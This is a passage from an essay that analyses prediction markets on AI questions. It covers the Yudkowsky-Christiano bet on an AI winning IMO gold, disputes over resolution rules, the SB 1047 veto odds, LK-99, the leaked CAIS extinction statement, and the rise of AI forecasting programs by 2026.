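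Some copies of the market page show a different result, "resolved Dec 9", N/A. That label belongs to the cash version that Manifold briefly ran alongside the mana market. The year is 2024, because the label was already there when traders were still betting mana early in 2025, so there was no five-month delay after the gold. When a user on Manifold asked why the cash market had closed, the answer was that its criteria weren't good enough and someone had converted it in haste. Manifold was willing to let people bet mana, but not prize money, on what Yudkowsky or Christiano would say.

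### The same medal in other markets

Another market on the same contest, run by a user called jack, didn't depend on either man. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* required an AI to reach a gold score on the 2025 problems within the human time limits, without the internet and without having seen the problems. Reliable publications had to report the result by 20 August. Earlier olympiads didn't count, so the dispute between Adam K and Neyman couldn't arise in this market.

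These rules were clearer than Chen's but looser in one respect, since developers didn't have to finish the AI before the contest. A trader objected that they could read the problems and then adjust the program to fit them. jack replied that most models are closed, so nobody outside could check when a developer had finished one, and that every version of the question involved trusting the developers to some extent. Christiano's ruling did require a finished system, but it gave companies the benefit of the doubt if they attempted the problems within a week.

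According to Manifold, the price of jack's market fell from 69% with 142 traders to 52% with 216, and then to 38% with 318 in a later copy. Chen's price fell in much the same way, so its decline probably came more from doubts about AI than from doubts about the judges. One trader did notice a gap between Chen's market and the others on the 2025 contest, and asked Chen how he would handle a half-hearted statement from either man.

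Small differences in the rules could reverse the result. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required an AI that at least some outsiders could use before the problems came out. Its creator, Lovre, resolved it NO on 29 July. A trader pointed to a new paper in which researchers had got gold-level answers from a public Google model. Lovre replied that the researchers had given the model hints, but promised that if the same prompts also worked on the 2026 contest, YES bettors would be refunded twice what they would have won. A real-money market, listed in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, relied on the Grand Challenge and on the AIMO Prize, a contest for open models. Traders there priced NO at 99.9 cents.

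| Market | Who or what decides | Main condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen's | Yudkowsky or Christiano | AI built before the 2025 contest (Christiano's reading) | YES |
| jack's | jack, by written rules | Gold reported within a month | Gold reported in time |
| Lovre's | Lovre | Outsiders could use the AI before the contest | NO |
| Dollar market | Two AI competitions | An AI wins either competition | NO at 99.9 cents |

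### How much did the gold settle?

Yudkowsky won the bet, but the result is only one bit of evidence. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better model of AI should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one at most. Someone who had favoured Christiano by nine to one should still favour him by nine to two.

In 2025, no AI solved problem 6, the hardest problem, and that result favored Christiano's view. It was a combinatorics problem, the kind he had thought would be hardest for machines. He had said in 2022 that if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, his opinions would move in the same direction, but by less than if it had solved them.

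The problems that year were also poor evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) that the meaning of a gold would depend on whether the problems suited machines. Its follow-up, *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. By those ratings, the five problems the AIs solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already do, and the sixth was "brutal", a rating that only two other IMO problems since 2000 had received. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, since the models had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps in five long proofs.

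On that account, the gold came from fairly gradual improvement and a convenient set of problems, which fits Christiano's picture of AI reasonably well. But he had put the chance of gold at 8%. He had already conceded before the contest that public progress in mathematics was fast, near the 90th percentile of what he expected. AI could advance smoothly but much faster than Christiano thought, and the bet can't distinguish that from the jumps Yudkowsky predicted. After the market resolved, one reader admitted to having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

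### When the question is Yudkowsky's opinion

Some markets are entirely about Yudkowsky's opinion. One was about whether he would think OpenAI's Superalignment team had succeeded. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than humans, and disbanded it in 2024. The market resolved NO.

Almost any judge would have reached that verdict, given what happened to the team. But while the market was open, its price was a poor guide to the team's chances, because a YES required the team to succeed and Yudkowsky to agree that it had. If a trader gave the team a 30% chance of succeeding, and thought Yudkowsky would accept a real success only one time in five, the right price was about 6%. A reader who took 6% as the chance of solving the problem would be far too pessimistic. The market would be more useful to someone who shares Yudkowsky's standards,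 since success by a looser standard wouldn't reassure them.

Christiano was a better judge for the IMO market because the medal threshold and time limit didn't depend on his opinion. He used what he knew about the original conversation to fill in the rest. Traders were right to call on the pair for that, and one trader protested on Manifold when someone dismissed them as "two random people". But the arrangement depended on a judge who would write long criteria for a play-money site and then concede in public, and Chen couldn't have made either man do that.

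Matthew Barnett's market on whether Yudkowsky would admit error depends on what Yudkowsky himself says. A low price could mean that traders expect him to be right, or that they expect him to be wrong and not admit it. Making the market conditional on an event that would count against him, such as an automated economy with people still alive, removes some of the ambiguity. Even then, a NO could reflect either stubbornness or a good reason not to concede, such as still expecting the disaster at a later date.

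## How do Mowshowitz and Alexander use market odds in their arguments?

Mowshowitz was thinking about prediction markets before Manifold existed. Mowshowitz (2018), in *Prediction Markets*, drew on his experience as a gambler to list five things a market needs if it is to thrive:

1. Its outcome must be well defined, even in unlikely cases, and winners must be confident of getting paid. An early market on Augur, a cryptocurrency platform, asked whether England would defeat Croatia in the World Cup, but left it unclear what a win in extra time would mean.
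2. It must pay out quickly, within days or at most a few weeks. People usually bet about ten times as much on a single game as on how many games the same team will win that season.
3. It must be likely to pay out at all. Mowshowitz used to bet on whether baseball's home teams or away teams would score more runs in a day, and one rained-out game cancelled everything. He put up with this because he got his money back within a day. Few people will put up with it for years.
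4. Other traders mustn't know important secrets. When a price looks wrong, an outsider has to wonder what someone else knows, and the sensible response is to walk away.
5. Somebody has to supply the winnings. It can be a gambler, an airline protecting itself against dearer oil, a donor who wants to know the answer, or someone who is simply mistaken.

The fifth condition follows from arithmetic. *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money"* (2024) explains that shareholders can all gain together because companies use their money to produce something. In a prediction market, traders can win only what other traders lose, and fees leave them worse off as a group.

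By these standards, many of Manifold's AI markets should have no traders. Yudkowsky's market on a good AGI outcome has attracted hundreds, even though its definition of "okay" is debatable, it closes in 2200 and it pays only if things go well. Mowshowitz was writing mainly about real-money markets. People will bet mana for fun or to make a point in markets that a professional gambler would ignore, but those motives give them little reason to correct a bad price. Mowshowitz ended his essay by recommending "surgical use" of markets for key pieces of information. He thought that somebody had to curate them, whereas Manifold lets anyone create a market on any question.

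### A veto and some free money

Mowshowitz used market odds in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024). The bill would have required anyone spending over $100 million on an AI model to publish safety protocols and follow them. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had just vetoed it. Opponents had said the bill would badly damage the AI industry. Mowshowitz reasoned that if they were right, shares in companies such as Nvidia should have risen on the veto, but they had hardly moved.

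Mowshowitz used market odds to answer a possible objection that the veto had been obvious and stock prices already reflected it. He replied that traders on Manifold and on Polymarket, a real-money exchange, had been far from certain, and that anyone who knew the outcome could have made easy money by betting on it. On 17 September, after comments by Newsom, the bill's chance of becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on Polymarket. At that price, a NO share cost about 80 cents and would pay a dollar within about two weeks if the bill failed, a return of 25%.

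Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in the same post, still thought the veto had been obvious to anyone paying attention. He called the prediction markets "low-iq throughout" and suggested there might not have been enough trading. Mowshowitz's own essay suggests another reason why someone could be nearly sure of the outcome and not bet. The question was clear and would be settled quickly, but the governor alone would decide it, and people close to him might already know his decision. So the odds show that few people were confident enough to bet heavily on a veto, though a close observer of Californian politics might still have been able to predict it.

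Before the veto, the odds also influenced people who weren't betting. In the discussion under *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant said the Manifold question was the only evidence they had seen for going above a base rate of 15%. Newsom did veto the bill, so the traders' odds were closer than the base rate.

Mowshowitz also used the odds to identify a day when important news arrived. On 17 September, when the bill's chances fell by 26 points, share prices did not move substantially. This is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one. If the law would have taken 20% off Nvidia's value, the news should have added about 5%, which people would have noticed. If it would have taken off 4%, the news should have added about 1%, and Nvidia's share price often moves by more than that for no clear reason.

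For his yearly predictions, Mowshowitz tries to keep the odds from influencing him. In *2024 ACX Predictions Blind Buy Sell Hold*, he wrote down his own probabilities before looking at Manifold. He could do this because Metaculus, a forecasting site where people don't bet, carried the same questions without showing any probabilities. Someone who looks at the price first may drift towards it, so their agreement with it means little. He also advised against making major bets right away, since the previous year had given him plenty of later chances to add to his positions. He opened his own markets on AI contest essays only to help him decide what to review.

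### Alexander's questions for 2028

Alexander opened his film market in early 2023, about a year before OpenAI revealed Sora, a program that turns text into video. Sora raised the price from about 30% to about 40%, and in *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024), he used the jump to show how much Sora had surprised people. His argument about making a film with Sora didn't depend on the market. He described the "dumbest possible way" to do it, in which GPT-4 would write a plot and expand it into a hundred-point outline, and Sora would turn each point into a minute of film. He didn't think this would work yet, partly because Sora couldn't keep the actors and style consistent, but he thought it needed incremental improvement rather than a grand breakthrough.

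The prices below come from a copy of Accrue's list of his markets from the first half of 2026.

| Question for 2028 | YES | Traders | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an AI make a full, high-quality film from a prompt? | 32% | 4,463 | What counts as high quality |
| Is AI at least as big a political issue as abortion? | 92% | 2,680 | How to measure an issue |
| Is there a visible AI-driven break in a US economic trend? | 42% | 618 | What most economists think caused it |
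| Can an AI play random computer games at human level without practice? | 43% | 553 | Which humans to compare it with |
| Do 350,000 Americans talk weekly to an AI they consider a romantic companion? | 87% | 521 | Whether to trust a survey |
| Can the AI critic Gary Marcus still get language models to make egregious errors? | 40% | 385 | What counts as egregious |

The film price is lower than it was just after Sora's release, although AI video has improved a lot since. This may be partly because less time is left and partly because traders are unsure what standard Alexander will apply. The question is about a "high-quality" film, but when he summarised it in 2024 he wrote "pretty good", which is a lower bar. As with the market on OpenAI's Superalignment team, the price depends on the judge's standard as well as the event, so the chance of a watchable AI film could be well above 32%.

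The question on politics could resolve differently depending on whether the judge looked at polls, campaign spending or new laws. At 92%, traders presumably expect AI to do well on most of these measures. The economic question is harder to interpret. A break in trend in GDP, GDP per person, unemployment or productivity could count, but most economists must also attribute it directly to AI. They can take years to agree on a cause, so a real change in 2027 could easily come too late to affect how the market resolves.

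Markets with precise criteria can also be hard to resolve. In *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), Alexander described this problem in a market that depended on the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training) in GPT-4. OpenAI released the model without saying how many it had.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a "supply chain risk". In *Mantic Monday: Groundhog Day* (2026), Alexander looked at several markets and found that traders gave the designation only a 28% chance of surviving in court and expected little lasting damage to the company. He said that he wouldn't otherwise have considered this view, but the odds had led him to basically believe it.

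His own Manifold market was on whether Anthropic would "escape" the designation by the end of the year. It had 229 traders and had resolved by June, with a last listed price of 87%, but the legal fight continued. In August a California court ruled against one designation, and in September an appeals court upheld another made under a different law, so whether Anthropic has escaped depends on which designation one means.

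### Did traders believe the headlines about LK-99?

In the summer of 2023, researchers in South Korea claimed that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor, carrying electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Prediction markets on the claim rose to between 40% and 50%, then fell to between 5% and 10% as the claim collapsed. In *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), Alexander said the markets had been "dumb to ever believe at all" because prices had followed media hype instead of expert opinion.

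Alexander thought there hadn't been enough smart money in the market to outweigh the people who wanted something exciting to be true. As evidence, he noted that the smartest physicists he knew had all been very sceptical. He had also made a profit betting against the claim himself, with Ṁ10,000 on Manifold and $100 on the real-money exchange Kalshi. And the biggest NO bettors on Manifold included two of its co-founders, several of its most successful traders, Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz, while the biggest YES bettors had no comparable record. Play money didn't explain the high odds, since prices on Polymarket and Kalshi had reached the 40s and 50s too.

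But most claims priced at 40% should turn out false, so the failure of LK-99 alone can't show that 40% was too high. Under the scoring rule in the Yudkowsky and Christiano bet, a forecast of 10% would beat one of 40% by only about 0.6 bits. Alexander's profit doesn't show much either. He made $30 on his $100, which suggests that he bought NO at 70 to 77 cents, when the market put the claim's chance at 23% to 30%, well below its peak.

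The list of bettors is better evidence, because anyone could have looked at it before the result was known. But Alexander added a note that weakens his explanation. Metaculus's most popular question had a lower forecast because its rules were stricter, but otherwise the raw forecasts there matched everyone else's. Forecasters on Metaculus don't bet, so a shortage of smart money can't explain their mistake. Either the same headlines misled them, or the early evidence was hard to judge. Alexander is probably right that 40% was too high, but he hasn't shown that better-funded traders would have corrected it.

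Alexander defended prediction markets by recalling his *Prediction Market FAQ*, which claimed only that a market would either be good or offer lots of free money. He said the LK-99 market had offered free money. That is a problem for Mowshowitz's argument about the veto, which assumed that somebody would have taken the free money if the answer had been obvious. Several well-known traders bet against LK-99, and the price still reached the 40s. Alexander himself would have bet more on Kalshi, but it took him too long to load money onto his account.

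### The leaked extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of the leading AI companies were going to sign it. Manifold Markets' *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes how news of the secret statement reached the site.

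On 20 May a user called Quinesweeper, who already knew about the statement, opened markets on whether another well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Traders quickly took the May market from 50% down to 10%. Then another user, Firstuserhere, began buying YES. The market had so little liquidity that bets of around Ṁ300 (about $3) made the price jump, and each time other traders pushed it back down.

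They had good reasons to do so. Nothing public suggested that a major statement would appear within days, and people knew Firstuserhere as a keen trader, so they didn't assume he had inside information. When Quinesweeper also bought YES, some suspected he planned to resolve his own market falsely. Manifold promised to correct the resolution if he did.

On 23 May a user called Hyperion, who had seen the statement and its release date, told two friends, and all three bet heavily on YES. They also filled the comments with jokes, which convinced some traders that it was a prank. Jack, one of the site's best forecasters, was 95% sure that somebody had inside information but was unsure of the timing. He put the chance of a statement by the end of May at 55%, bet NO on the May market and YES on the later two, and lost a sizeable amount of mana.

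The outsiders should have left under Mowshowitz's fourth condition, but the suspicion of insider trading attracted a crowd, perhaps because traders had only mana to lose. The case also tests Alexander's claim in *Mantic Monday: The Monkey's Paw Curls* (2026) that insider trading should only increase accuracy. The price became more accurate, but much less than it could have. A few insiders had agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying at low prices. On the last morning, the price was still at 59%. Then the AI writer Katja Grace, who had signed the statement, saw it go online and bought YES until the price reached 92%.

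CAIS had asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. He sold his YES shares, and later unlisted the market and asked Manifold whether it could delete it, without naming the organisation that wanted this. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, but that he could hide comments. He hid some, and together these steps only made people more curious.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said afterwards that an early leak might have come before the organisation had a press release ready. He accepted that the market could help people know whether a statement was coming, but thought that spoiling the release would have left the public worse informed overall. Manifold apologised for any stress but doubted that deletion was the solution, because it had never deleted a market before and doing so would attract attention. One commenter wanted a rule against deleting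 markets for any reason connected with their subject, since careful observers would learn something from the deletion itself.

Hendrycks had the better argument about the value of the information, since it is hard to think of anyone who needed to know a week early that a statement was coming. But by the time CAIS complained, deleting the market would probably have spread the secret further. It would have been better if the people trusted with the statement hadn't traded on it or told their friends. Hyperion said afterwards that many of Manifold's AI markets are "heavily insider traded". If so, a strange price on an AI company's plans may be worth taking seriously even when only a few people have bet.

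### Alexander in 2026

By 2026 real-money prediction markets had become a large industry, and Alexander was disappointed with what they had achieved. In *Mantic Monday: The Monkey's Paw Curls*, he listed the questions he thought important disagreements depended on, including whether scaling up AI would lead to AGI and whether AI would be misaligned. Such questions often take years to settle, are conditional on other events or are hard to resolve, and the exchanges were making plenty of money from sport.

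Alexander also collected disputes over rules. Polymarket traders had bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, then argued about whether a particular jacket counted as a suit. He thought all but one of these disputes came from honest ambiguity. Prediction market companies obsess over their rules, he wrote, but "you just can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand". He was intrigued by the idea of having language models write the rules, since people find it tedious to list unlikely cases.

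Two forecasts that Alexander compared in *Groundhog Day* show the effect of wording. A Manifold market with 25 forecasters gave a 41% chance that observers and the media wouldn't consider the 2026 American midterm elections "free and fair". A similar Metaculus question, which allowed for isolated problems, gave a 92% chance that the elections would meet its standard. Alexander suspected that the Manifold traders might be worried about minor criticisms from observers, and he found the Metaculus figure reassuring.

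AI programs have become good at forecasting. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one made by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes and $8 worth of research, it estimated a 7% chance. A rival program estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, estimated 5% to 10%. Nobody will know for years whether any of them is right. Alexander points out that the share of questions a forecaster gets right means little unless we know how hard the questions were, so the useful test is to give different forecasters the same questions.

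AI forecasters improved quickly on such tests. Alexander noted that in May 2026, on Metaculus's figures, AI was approaching the site's combined human forecast but was still far behind its professionals. By November, Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on ordinary questions. He contrasted them with prediction markets, which cover few questions and are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

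Forecasting programs make it harder to justify citing a small Manifold market on an ordinary question. A program can give a forecast in minutes, and the person asking can choose the wording. But a market price is public, and anyone who thinks it is wrong can bet against it. Alexander argued in 2024 that the biggest advantage of prediction markets might be trust rather than accuracy, since people have no particular reason to believe a company's forecasting program. Market prices and program forecasts may also become harder to tell apart, because programs trade on Manifold too, and Manifold already had a league for them by early 2024.

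The programs are less helpful on the questions that AI safety writers care about most. In a test about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to still rated them below top human forecasters on these. AI progress is hard for both humans and AIs to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would that year solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, and AI solved one before the year ended. A Manifold price on AI in 2028 could easily be too low for the same reason, even with thousands of traders and perfect rules.
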